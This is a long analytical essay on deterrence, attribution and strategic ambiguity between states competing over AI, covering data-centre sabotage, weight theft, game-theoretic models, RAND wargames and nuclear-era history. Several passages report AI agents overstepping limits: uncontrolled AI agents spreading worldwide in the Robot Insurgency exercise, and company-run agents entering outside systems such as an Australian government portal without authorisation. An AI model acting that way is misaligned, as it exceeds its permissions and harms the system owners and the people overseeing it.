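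The saboteur could remove the doubt by claiming responsibility, but it would then invite retaliation. The state that owns the data centre wants to deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate, but it may not know whom to punish. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, discusses attacks against AI projects in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He warns that many of these attacks, including cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, could remain covert, which would weaken any threat of punishment.

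### How suspicion of one rival encourages others

Poor attribution may allow an attacker to escape punishment. Baliga and colleagues show that it also links the behaviour of otherwise unconnected attackers.

Their model has one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker gets a chance to strike, and it knows privately how much it would gain. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as the systems affected and the style of any malicious code. The signal can mislead the defender in three ways:

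- **A false alarm:** the defender sees signs of an attack when there was none.
- **A detection failure:** an attack happens and the defender notices nothing unusual.
- **Misidentification:** the evidence points to the wrong attacker.

The defender benefits from retaliating against the guilty party but is worse off if it punishes an innocent one, so it retaliates only if it is confident enough that it has identified the attacker. An attacker strikes if its gain is greater than the extra punishment it expects as a result. That extra punishment depends on how much more likely it is to be punished if it attacks than if it doesn't.

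Suppose the evidence after an intrusion fits two rivals, A and B, equally well. If each attacks as often as the other, the defender thinks there is a 50% chance that B was responsible. If A starts attacking three times as often as B, that falls to 25%. B is then less likely to face retaliation, so it has more reason to attack.

Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States instinctively blames Russia and China for every cyberattack, North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity.

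An attacker can exploit this by imitating another state. American authorities say Russian military intelligence tried to make its attack on the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics look North Korean. In the model, the most tempting states to imitate are those that are aggressive and whose attacks are usually easy to detect and identify. Baliga and colleagues think this helps explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for attacks that appear to come from China. China's reputation makes it a convenient state to imitate, which makes it easier for China to claim that someone else was responsible.

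### Why better detection can backfire

In the model, better evidence makes it easier for a defender to deter attacks if it reduces false alarms, reveals more attacks that the defender can reliably trace, or improves detection in general without making the defender worse at identifying attackers. But detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the additional ones are hard to trace.

Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest produce evidence that looks Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to look Israeli, look Saudi or go undetected. Israel attacks in 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50%. Israeli-looking evidence therefore comes from an Israeli attack 76% of the time, just enough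 for Iran to retaliate, and Saudi-looking evidence always comes from a Saudi attack.

Now suppose Iran starts to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. Evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is no longer reliable, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so Iran's confidence in evidence pointing to Israel also falls below 75%. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both rivals attack whenever they can.

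Looking for conclusive evidence can also lead to more attacks. In another example, the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. Finding the code after an attack proves that North Korea was responsible. When the code is missing, North Korea seems less likely to be guilty, so the United States becomes less willing to act on weaker evidence. As a result, North Korea's attack rate rises from 25% to 33%.

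These results depend on attackers having some idea of how well the defender can trace them. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, warned potential attackers that the United States could locate them. But a government that wants rivals to believe such a warning may have to show how it traces attacks, which could help them avoid detection next time.

A defender can do better by committing in advance to a policy of retaliation. Every attacker then attacks less often, but the best policy increases retaliation selectively. The defender may do better to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous, and to concentrate on the rivals that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga and colleagues advise the United States to respond firmly when its information is good and accept that it can't deter every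 cyberattack.

The model also supports Schelling's warning about easy ways out. Giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence, because the defender may be tempted to use it whenever the evidence is uncertain. Baliga and colleagues leave out the wider dangers of escalation, such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal. They also assume that the defender would be willing to retaliate if it knew who was responsible, so their model shows how uncertainty weakens a threat that would otherwise be credible.

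### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND tested how people might respond to this kind of uncertainty in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on how to respond. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

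In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Participants didn't know who was responsible. Their preferred response depended heavily on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
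| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

Participants thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. They found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action.

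In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through systems worldwide. A government that had already acted against China would have alienated a country whose help it now needed.

Four exercises can't show how often a real government would make this mistake. Smith and colleagues made small changes between runs and don't report how many participants favoured each response. The scenario was also designed to make attribution difficult. The exercises are still useful evidence that attribution can determine what kind of response a government wants, as well as whether it responds at all.

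### What a state has to prove

Suppose C is considering sabotaging one of D's data centres, with the same payoffs as before, so C is deterred only if it puts the chance of a response above 0.6. C thinks D would respond with probability 0.8 if it knew who was responsible, but would identify C only 70% of the time. The chance of a response is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is below the threshold, so C attacks. False accusations weaken deterrence further, because they make C less sure that it will be safe if it holds back.

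D has to convince C beforehand that it could trace an attack to C. D doesn't have to prove this to C after an attack, because C already knows whether it ordered one. D would be more convincing if it had a record of correct attributions and no well-known mistakes. In 1998, for example, the US defence department at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. Three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel were responsible.

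Allies and voters may want to see the evidence before they support retaliation. Publishing it may expose how D obtained it, so D again has to choose between concealing and revealing. Washington could accept that risk after the Soviets shot down the Korean airliner, but might not if its best evidence came from a unique source inside a Chinese laboratory.

Even good evidence about where an intrusion came from may not show that a government wanted it. In 2026, AI agents run by companies entered outside systems, including an Australian government portal, without authorisation. A victim could correctly trace such an intrusion to a company and still have no hostile state to punish.

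Accidents like these can make deliberate attacks safer for the attacker. Suppose D retaliates only if it is at least 75% sure that C's government ordered an intrusion. If the government ordered 16 of every 20 intrusions that D traces to C's territory, D is 80% sure and retaliates. If companies' agents then accidentally cause another four that look the same, the government is responsible for only 16 out of 24, or 67%, and D no longer retaliates. Such accidents have the same effect as false alarms in the attribution model, so preventing them should strengthen deterrence between states.

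D could instead announce that it will hold governments responsible for whatever their companies' agents do. It would no longer have to prove intent, and C would have a stronger reason to control its companies. But D would sometimes punish a government for an accident, and it would have trouble objecting if others applied the same rule to its own companies.

An incident channel is a less dangerous way to separate accidents from attacks. If C promptly reported the four accidents and supplied records that D could check against its own, D could set them aside and be 80% sure about the rest. D would then have reason to be suspicious if C failed to report an intrusion. But the reports would be worth little without records that D could check.

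Participants in the RAND exercises wanted to set up a back channel to China about rogue AI agents before a crisis, so that both sides would already be familiar with the danger. The US–China incident channel could serve this purpose, but until the two governments agree on what they must report, neither can treat the other's silence as evidence of an attack.

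## How deliberate ambiguity about a commitment works

A government that can't be sure who attacked it, or wants to protect a secret method, may prefer not to say exactly how it would respond. This deliberate vagueness is called strategic ambiguity. A state can be vague about four things, and each leaves its rival guessing about something different. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| What D leaves vague | Example | What C has to guess |
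|---|---|---|
| Where the line lies | D warns against "destabilising" AI projects without defining them | Whether its project counts |
| What the response would be | D promises "serious consequences" for stealing model weights | How much it would lose |
| Whether D would respond | D "reserves the right" to retaliate for sabotage | How likely it is to lose anything |
| What D is able to do | D won't say whether it can disable C's data centres | Whether D could carry out a threat |

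A state can be clear about what would trigger a response but vague about what the response would be. In 1996, for example, the US defence secretary William Perry said that the response to a chemical attack would be "absolutely overwhelming", but declined to give details. As Sagan (2000) explains in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, the United States had given up chemical and biological weapons and wanted rivals to wonder whether it would use nuclear ones.

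### Vagueness and ignorance

A state can be deliberately vague only about something it knows or has decided. Much of the uncertainty about AI isn't deliberate, because governments themselves don't know how fast the technology will advance or what it will make possible.

Sarah Kreps argues in her RAND collection with colleagues that the main danger before AGI arrives is that states are unsure what their rivals can do, what they intend and where their thresholds lie. She calls this period the "pre-AGI zone" and compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks faster development could be safer if rivals could follow each other's progress through published test results, compute tracking and energy use.

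Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. The two also disagree about how long the uncertain period will last. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps's case for speed depends on openness. A fast, secret race would shorten the dangerous period but also leave governments less time to correct a mistake about their rivals.

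In a crisis, it matters whether D is vague by choice or because it doesn't know where the line should be, since only in the first case can it privately tell C where the line is. C may not be able to distinguish the two cases, because D could give the same vague warning in both.

### What vagueness is for

One purpose of deliberate ambiguity is to cover several acts with a single threat. Suppose C could gain 60 by stealing D's model weights or 20 by copying its training methods, and would lose 40 if D responded to either. By the formula in the original worked example, D deters the theft of weights if C thinks the chance of a response is above 0.6, and the copying of methods if C thinks it is above 0.33.

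| D's warning | Chance of a response to stealing weights | Chance of a response to copying methods | What C does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions only the weights | 0.8 | 0 | Copies the methods |
| Covers "American AI" in general | 0.65 | 0.4 | Neither |
| Is so vague that C doubts it | 0.5 | 0.4 | Steals the weights |

The clear warning protects the weights, but C can also infer from it that copying the methods is safe. Critics made a similar complaint about US secretary of state Dean Acheson, who left South Korea out of a description of America's defensive perimeter in January 1950. North Korea invaded that June, though historians dispute whether the speech influenced the decision. The last row of the table shows the opposite risk, that D weakens its most important threat by applying it too broadly.

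A vague threat can also spare D a war it doesn't want because, unlike a firm public pledge, it leaves D free to back down. But C can see this too and may count on D to yield.

Finally, vagueness can restrain an ally. A state with an unconditional promise of protection may provoke its rival, knowing that its protector will have to help. In a milder version of this problem, AI companies might spend less on defending their American data centres if Washington promised to retaliate for every attack on one.

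### Leaving something to chance

Schelling used the idea of "the threat that leaves something to chance" to explain how a state could credibly threaten a war that would be disastrous for itself. D takes a step, such as moving its forces close to C's, that could lead to war through an accident or a misunderstanding. It doesn't threaten to start the war on purpose.

Suppose war would cost each side 1,000, while yielding would cost D only 30. C knows that D would never choose war. But D has positioned its forces so that, if C crosses the line, there is a 6% chance of war whatever D wants. Otherwise D will yield and C will gain 60. C's expected gain from crossing is

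0.94 × 60 − 0.06 × 1,000 = 56.4 − 60 = −3.6,

so C holds back, although it knows that D is unwilling to fight.

The danger is real for D as well. If one challenger in five is undeterrable, D faces a 1.2% chance of war and an expected loss of

0.2 × (0.94 × 30 + 0.06 × 1,000) ≈ 17.6.

D would still rather accept this than make no threat and lose 30 every time.

Vague words alone don't create such a threat. A president who says "we might respond" keeps control of the decision, so C only has to work out what the president would choose. In Schelling's version, the president doesn't fully control what happens next. A cyberattack that might spread beyond its target data centre would carry this kind of risk.

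### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Ambiguity about capability can deter an attack even when a state has no advanced weapons. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a strong state, A, facing a weak state, B, that may have secretly built such weapons. B can admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, or keep them out. A may be a dove that doesn't want to attack, a hawk that does, or an opportunist that wants to attack only if B is unarmed. B's leader also has a small chance of being a "crazy" type who might share the weapons with terrorists.

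Suppose B loses 100 if A attacks, but weapons would reduce this loss by 60. A weapons programme costs 12 and works half the time. A has a 30% chance of being a dove and is otherwise an opportunist.

If inspectors reveal everything, A attacks an unarmed B 70% of the time and leaves an armed B alone. The programme therefore saves B an expected 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35. This is more than the programme costs, so B tries to arm.

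Without inspections, A can't see whether B is armed, so the weapons help B only after an attack has begun. If the chance of an attack is p, the programme is worth 0.5 × 60 × p, or 30p, and B would rather save its money if p is below 0.4. But B can't always stay unarmed, because A would realise this and attack. B therefore arms just often enough to hold p at 0.4. B's expected loss falls from 47 to 40, and A is less likely to face an armed rival.

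An armed B has a reason to keep quiet too. If it revealed its weapons, A might conclude that B's leader was the dangerous type and attack.

Ambiguity doesn't always help A. If weapons are so expensive that B wouldn't build them anyway, A gains nothing from ambiguity. If they are cheap, B will probably build them either way, and an opportunist would like to know whether B has succeeded. Ambiguity also causes mistakes, because an opportunist sometimes attacks a B that turns out to be armed.

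This complicates the case for inspecting AI projects. In the model, demanding inspections always makes B more likely to arm, because A can't promise to leave B alone if the inspectors find nothing. A weak state might likewise speed up its AI programme if inspections would show a stronger rival how far behind that programme was. The remedy would be a credible assurance that the rival wouldn't exploit what it learned.

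### Whether vague threats trap the states that make them

Sagan argues that even a vague threat can bind the leader who makes it. If deterrence fails, the leader may feel forced to act to protect a reputation for keeping commitments. Sagan calls this a "commitment trap". The threat deters because it makes retaliation more likely, which also makes it dangerous.

For example, suppose a vague nuclear threat reduces the chance of a chemical attack from 20% to 10%, but raises the chance of a nuclear response to such an attack from 5% to 30%. The overall chance of nuclear use then rises from 1% to 3%, even though a chemical attack is half as likely.

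Sagan's main evidence is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if offensive missiles appeared in Cuba, without saying what he would do. When American intelligence found them in October, he told his advisers he should have said the month before that he didn't care. Because he had warned Moscow, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. His warning seems to have committed him to respond, but he was still free to choose a blockade over an air strike.

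The 1991 Gulf War shows how hard such threats are to assess. President George H. W. Bush had privately ruled out nuclear retaliation for a chemical attack, but his secretary of state, James Baker, deliberately gave Iraq's foreign minister the impression that it was possible. Other officials departed from the agreed message, including a general who promised "something worse, something terrible" and later admitted that he had made it up.

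Iraq didn't use chemical or biological weapons, and Iraqi officials later credited the nuclear threat. Sagan finds the evidence inconclusive because the officials had political reasons to credit the threat and Baker had also threatened to remove the regime. Bush's letter to Saddam Hussein had also warned against terrorism and the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, yet Iraq ordered terrorist attacks and set the fields on fire. The memoirs that revealed Bush's decision may also have weakened later vague threats, because rivals now know that this one was a bluff.

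The French strategist Bruno Tertrais rejected the idea of a trap. In a reply quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he asked why a trap would exist if nobody had promised a nuclear response, and doubted that a president would make such a grave decision to protect a reputation.

An experiment supports Tertrais. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *The "Commitment Trap" Revisited*, gave 1,000 US citizens a scenario in which a president's threat failed to prevent a North Korean chemical attack. Backing down after an explicit nuclear threat lowered the president's public approval, but backing down after a vague one did not. Ordering a nuclear strike caused a bigger backlash than being caught bluffing, and neither kind of threat increased participants' support for nuclear use.

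These results suggest that a vague nuclear threat has little or no audience cost among the American public. That makes it safer for the president but less convincing to a rival, who can see that backing down would do the president little political harm. The experiment didn't test how foreign governments would react, or whether a president might feel bound anyway, as Kennedy did. Voters might also be less forgiving of a leader who failed to impose sanctions for a theft, since sanctions are much easier to support than a nuclear strike.

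### Taiwan, Israel and Iraq

The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980 and has no formal obligation to fight for it, but still sells it weapons. MIRI describes the implicit red line as the start of a large-scale Chinese attack, and the threatened response as possible military intervention and severe economic consequences. The line is less clear for smaller moves, such as a partial blockade. This ambiguity is meant to discourage China from invading, and to discourage Taiwan from declaring independence in the belief that American troops would have to defend it.

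China hasn't invaded Taiwan and Taiwan hasn't formally declared independence, but the reason is disputed. Supporters of the American policy of ambiguity credit it with restraining both sides. Sceptics point out that invading across a wide strait is difficult, that war would damage China's economy, and that for much of this period American forces were far stronger than China's. President Biden said several times that the United States would defend Taiwan, while his officials insisted that the policy hadn't changed. We therefore can't tell from the record how much of the restraint came from vagueness and how much from American strength, or even how vague the policy seemed in Beijing.

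Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though governments widely believe that it does. *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), a seminar note, calls this particularly puzzling, because deterrence theory seems to imply that a state with powerful weapons should reveal them. One explanation is that Israel's rivals already believe it has the weapons, so it gets most of the deterrence without announcing them. Baliga and Sjöström note that an announcement might invite sanctions or encourage an arms race.

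Israel has largely avoided sanctions over its arsenal, but its record on deterrence is mixed. Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973, and Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities in 1991. Some analysts credit the suspected arsenal with keeping Egypt's and Syria's aims limited and Iraq's warheads conventional. Others give more weight to Israel's conventional forces and American support. Israel's silence also didn't stop Iraq, Libya and Syria from pursuing nuclear programmes, although an open arsenal might have led more states in the region to try.

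Iraq had chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s but no longer had them by the end of the decade. According to Baliga and Sjöström, Saddam told his inner circle this but refused to remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a similar dilemma, in which one adversary is tempted to attack a weak state and another to attack a state that is growing stronger. For Saddam, these adversaries were probably Iran and the United States. The United States invaded in March 2003, and its forces found no stockpiles.

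On one reading, Saddam's ambiguity caused the invasion by convincing Washington that he was hiding something. But Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and declared that it had no banned weapons, so by then it may have been trying and failing to end the doubt. Washington might also have invaded anyway, since removing Saddam had been official US policy since 1998. In any case, Iraq shows how doubt about a state's weapons can stop protecting it. The Bush administration argued that Saddam might give weapons to terrorists, and a government that believes this about a rival has a reason to attack before it is sure what the rival has.

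### A vague public posture backed by a private plan

*AI Security Priorities*, published by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues in July 2026, proposed a strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of American AI. The government would write a detailed, largely classified plan for its own officials and a short, deliberately less specific public statement. The agenda's main table ranks the strategy first in importance among the priorities its experts considered, though the strategy's own section heading ranks it tenth.

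In public, the United States would be clearest about which acts it wouldn't tolerate. It would disclose less about its exact responses, which might include sanctions and diplomatic penalties, and would protect its intelligence sources. Gekker and colleagues want to avoid a public list that fixes a punishment for each act. They also warn that naming particular AI assets as strategic could show rivals what is valuable and poorly defended.

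In the private plan, officials could agree in advance what would be proportionate and how to act when the accused state denies responsibility. They would also be less likely to contradict each other the way officials did in 1991. But rivals wouldn't see the plan, and a government without one could publish the same statement. So the plan would strengthen deterrence mainly by changing how Washington behaved after a theft, which rivals could observe.

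In a later essay, Sagan recommends replacing vague threats of nuclear retaliation for biological attacks and cyberattacks with deterrence by denial, which for AI would mean protecting model weights better. The agenda also recommends better protection for weights. The penalties it suggests are far milder than nuclear retaliation, so a president who felt trapped into imposing them would do much less harm.

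According to Gekker and colleagues, no American office is yet responsible for extending deterrence policy to AI, and the government hasn't said how it would respond if AI were stolen or sabotaged. The current vagueness may therefore reflect indecision more than strategy.

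## Whether ambiguity deters without an advantage

Even accidental vagueness might deter a rival. A sceptic could reply that vague threats work only on weaker states, which have reason to fear the state making them whatever it says. The original worked example can be used to test this. C gains 60 if D yields, loses 40 if D responds, and puts the chance of a response at 0.4. If D says only that it "might" respond, C has no reason to change that estimate, so it expects to gain 20 and crosses.

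Vagueness about the size of the response doesn't help either. If C thinks it is equally likely to lose 10 or 70, its average loss is still 40.

A Biden-era article about Taiwan in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on strategy, argues that clear statements would probably not do much better. Its reasons are that nobody knows whether the United States would risk war with China, and that nobody will search old speeches for clues in a crisis. It concludes that strategists should make the most of the ambiguity. The argument is fair about resolve, since a promise that D could make just as easily without meaning it would also leave C's estimate at 0.4. It is weaker about red lines, because C can learn from a clear statement which acts D objects to, even if it learns nothing about D's willingness to respond.

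### Adding one advantage at a time

Suppose first that D has an advantage in resolve, so that C puts the chance of a response at 0.7. C's expected gain becomes

0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 40 = 18 − 28 = −10,

and C holds back. If D instead has an advantage in capability and could make C lose 100, C's expected gain is

0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100 = 36 − 40 = −4,

and C again holds back.

Suppose instead that D's advantage is in its options, and it has a limited response with which D loses 20 in all and C ends up 10 worse off than if it hadn't crossed. A resolved D would lose 100 by yielding and 50 by responding in full, so it prefers the limited response. An unresolved D would lose 30 by yielding, so it prefers the limited response too. C therefore expects to lose 10 by crossing, whatever it believes about D's type.

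| D's position | Chance of a response | C's loss if D responds | C's expected gain | Largest prize C would forgo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage | 0.4 | 40 | 20 | 27 |
| More resolve | 0.7 | 40 | −10 | 93 |
| More capability | 0.4 | 100 | −4 | 67 |
| A cheap limited response | 1 | 10 | −10 | Any prize that the response can cancel out |

The last advantage is the hardest to obtain, because the limited response has to cancel out C's gain and also leave C worse off than before. If C has already copied model weights worth 60, D can't take them back, so the penalty would have to take 70 from C to leave it 10 worse off. A limited response that is too weak makes things worse, because it gives D the easy way out that worried Schelling. If the response left C 10 better off, D would still choose it as the option that harms D least, and C would cross however resolved it thought D was.

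The sceptic is therefore right about the basic case, in which D has no advantage and C crosses. But "inferiors" is a misleading word for the rivals that a vague threat deters, because C's decision depends on how D's threat compares with the prize, not on which state is stronger. A small state that could make C lose 100 might deter a C that could do it far more damage in return, as long as C saw a 40% chance of a response. Even a superior D, with advantages in both resolve and capability, would not deter a C that valued the prize at more than about 233.

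### A danger that both sides share

D may be able to deter C without any advantage if crossing the line is dangerous for both of them. Suppose it brings a 5% risk of an escalation that would cost each side 1,000. If this risk arises as soon as C crosses, whatever D then decides, C's expected gain is

20 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −30.

State C holds back, even though state D would suffer just as much. A data centre that also carried military communications might create this kind of shared risk, because an attack on it could look like the start of a war.

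No level of risk reliably deters C if the escalation can begin only after D responds. A 5% risk then raises D's loss from responding from 50 to 100, which is what a resolved D loses by yielding. It also raises C's loss from a response to 90, so C's expected gain from crossing is 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 90 = 0. If the risk were higher, even a resolved D would yield, and C would know this and cross. C would also cross if the risk were below 5%, because its expected gain would then be positive.

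That exact match is a coincidence of the numbers, but Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) finds the same tension in a model of conventional wars that might turn nuclear by accident. When the problem is that war would do the challenger too little harm, this risk helps deterrence and lets the defender manage with smaller forces. It hurts deterrence when the problem is the defender's willingness to fight, and the defender then needs larger forces.

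In Schram's model, the danger also grows the longer the fighting lasts, so both sides have a reason to finish quickly. Schram suggests this could help explain why the Soviet Union acted so forcefully in Hungary in 1956. An attacker that feared escalation over AI might similarly prefer one large strike to a series of small ones, which would undermine MAIM's idea of starting at the bottom of the escalation ladder.

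### Cautious rivals, small prizes and doubtful attackers

C may also be unable to put a single number on the chance of a response. Suppose it can say only that the chance is between 0.1 and 0.7. The midpoint is 0.4, but if C plans for the worst, it will act as if the chance were 0.7 and hold back.

Economists call this Ellsberg ambiguity, after the Ellsberg who wrote about blackmail. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* applies it to Taiwan. In its model, a clear American promise to protect Taiwan leads it to spend less on its own defence, while neutrality invites a Chinese attack. Deterrence is strongest when the United States is ambiguous, because China then acts as if American forces would come and Taiwan acts as if they wouldn't.

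This is probably the best theoretical argument for ambiguity between equals, but it depends on which outcome the rival fears most. Suppose C also thinks there is a chance, between zero and a half, that D will inflict a loss of 40 on it even if C holds back. In the worst case, C's expected loss is 20 if it holds back and only 10 if it crosses, so caution now leads C to cross. A government that fears what a rival would do with superintelligence could easily think this way.

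A vague threat can also deter C if C doesn't want the prize very much. When D has no advantage, C holds back from any prize worth less than about 27. Sawada and colleagues derive a similar cutoff that also allows for the chance that C wins the fight. If D's response would stop C only half the time, the cutoff falls to 20.

Baliga and Sjöström's model of hidden weapons shows the same pattern for a weak state facing a strong one. Doubt about whether a state is armed protects an unarmed state from rivals with only a modest interest in attacking, but rivals with more to gain attack anyway. So, contrary to the sceptic, ambiguity can deter a stronger state, but mainly one that doesn't much want to attack.

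Finally, C may doubt its own strength. Suppose C has a tool for stealing model weights that it thinks is equally likely to work 80% of the time or never. Its overall chance of success is 0.4, and D might respond even to a failed attempt, so C's expected gain is

0.4 × 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 40 = 14.4 − 16 = −1.6.

C holds back only until it can test the tool. If C learns that the tool works, its expected gain rises to 12.8 and it attacks. D can prolong C's doubt by hiding its defences, though C may then guess that they are weak. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken warns that rivals who discount American capabilities because they are classified may be too confident of winning, and so more willing to use force. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* shows that states can have good reasons to keep each other uncertain about their military strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

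### When silence looks like weakness

If a strong state could easily prove its strength, a rival may wonder why a silent state hasn't done so. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them and can't lie about the number. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Each seller therefore does best to reveal the true number.

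Economists call this unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes the worst.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, apply this to an attack. They aim to show that a competent AI adviser can harm the defender it is trying to help. In their model, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the payoffs depend on which it is and on what the attacker does.

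| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | Defender gets 0, attacker gets −2 | Defender gets −10, attacker gets 3 |
| Minor attack | Defender gets 2, attacker gets 1 | Both get 2 |
| No attack | Defender gets 3, attacker gets 2 | Defender gets 3, attacker gets 0 |

An attacker that doesn't know whether the defender is strong or weak expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from not attacking. It chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2 either way.

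Now suppose the AI system can publicly prove that the defender is strong. It will do so whenever the defender is strong, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. But if the system is silent, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. A weak defender gets −10, so the average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The defender would be better off if the system had committed in advance to saying nothing. Without that commitment, a promise to stay silent isn't credible, because the system would always reveal that a strong defender is strong.

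A government could try to make the same commitment by adopting a general rule of not commenting on a type of capability. The rule would protect the government when it was weak, but the government would be tempted to break the rule whenever it was strong.

### Why a strong state might stay silent

Unravelling depends on strong states having no good reason to stay silent, but they often need to keep their capabilities secret. An article in War on the Rocks considers methods of disabling North Korean missiles before launch. These methods could become largely or entirely useless if North Korea understood the flaws they exploit. A state with such methods may say nothing, as Green and Long found for clandestine capabilities generally, so a rival can't distinguish it from a state that has none.

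Strong states may also hide their strength to gain surprise. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) models a state that would get a better bargain by proving its strength but would fight better if its opponent underestimated it. Such a state sometimes pretends to be weak. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, armed states stay quiet because they fear looking dangerous, and this fear also prevents unravelling. If the strong power were less worried about a reckless leader having weapons, armed states would always reveal theirs, and a state's silence would show that it was unarmed.

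These exceptions apply to some AI capabilities more than others. A state could let inspectors count its chips without making the chips less useful, so refusing would raise suspicion that it had few. Demonstrating a flaw in a rival's training software would be riskier, so a state's silence about such flaws is much weaker evidence that it knows of none.

A state can't prove its resolve the way a seller can prove how many apples are in a box, but costly signals can have a similar effect. In the example of sunk costs, a resolved D could show that it is resolved by spending just over 30. When C puts the chance of a response at 0.4, a resolved D has good reason to do so, because otherwise C will cross and D will lose 50. C can then treat a D that doesn't spend the 30 as unresolved. When C puts the chance at 0.7, it holds back anyway, so a resolved D has no reason to spend anything and C learns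 nothing when D doesn't. Ambiguity about resolve is therefore most likely to last where D already has the advantage.

### Probing

In Mattsson and colleagues' game, ambiguity led the attacker to choose a small attack but didn't stop it from attacking. C can also use a small attack to gather information, by watching how D responds before deciding whether to go further.

Suppose D has the advantage in resolve, so C won't cross outright. C can first probe with a minor intrusion into one of D's laboratories. A resolved D reacts, C loses 5, and C stops. An unresolved D does nothing, and C goes on to take the full prize. C's expected gain is

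0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 5 = 18 − 3.5 = 14.5.

Probing has turned C's expected loss of 10 into a gain, and D's advantage no longer protects it. To deter the probe, D's reaction would have to inflict a loss of about 26 on C, well over half of what C would lose from a response to the full crossing, and governments rarely punish minor intrusions that severely.

D has another remedy if it can react with little loss to itself. An unresolved D would then react too, since a small loss now could prevent a loss of 30 later. C would see the same reaction from both types and learn nothing, so its estimate would stay at 0.7 and it would hold back. This is a good reason to prepare mild responses and use them consistently.

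C can also draw the wrong lesson from a probe. D may ignore a minor intrusion because it seems too trivial to answer, but still be willing to retaliate for a major theft. If C mistakes that restraint for a lack of resolve, the probe may lead to a conflict that neither side wanted.

### Gradual encroachment

C may instead use Schelling's salami tactics and cross the line in small steps. Suppose it gains its 60 in five steps worth 12 each, and each step reduces a resolved D's payoff by 20. Responding reduces D's payoff by 50 and prevents further steps, but doesn't reverse the earlier ones.

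No step is worth responding to on its own, because D would give up 50 to save 20. D has to consider the steps still to come. If it responds to the first step, it saves 100. If it waits until C has taken three, only 40 is left to save, and D should let the rest go. So even a resolved D can lose everything if it is slow to see what C is doing.

Vagueness about the line has an advantage here. If D announced that it would respond only to the third step, C could safely take the first two. Under a vague warning, C has to worry about every step. With 12 to gain and 40 to lose, it will hold back from even the first if it puts the chance of a response above

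12 / (12 + 40) ≈ 0.23.

But ambiguity protects against encroachment only if C believes that D would treat a small step as the start of a large one and respond in full. If C expects D to scale its response down in proportion, C risks losing only 8 per step, and the threshold returns to 12/20, or 0.6.

This is hard to do with AI because a new model may be a step towards superintelligence or an attempt to keep up with competitors. D may not know how many steps there are or which one its rival has reached. If D drew no line because it couldn't agree on one, it is also likely to argue over each new model until little remains to protect.

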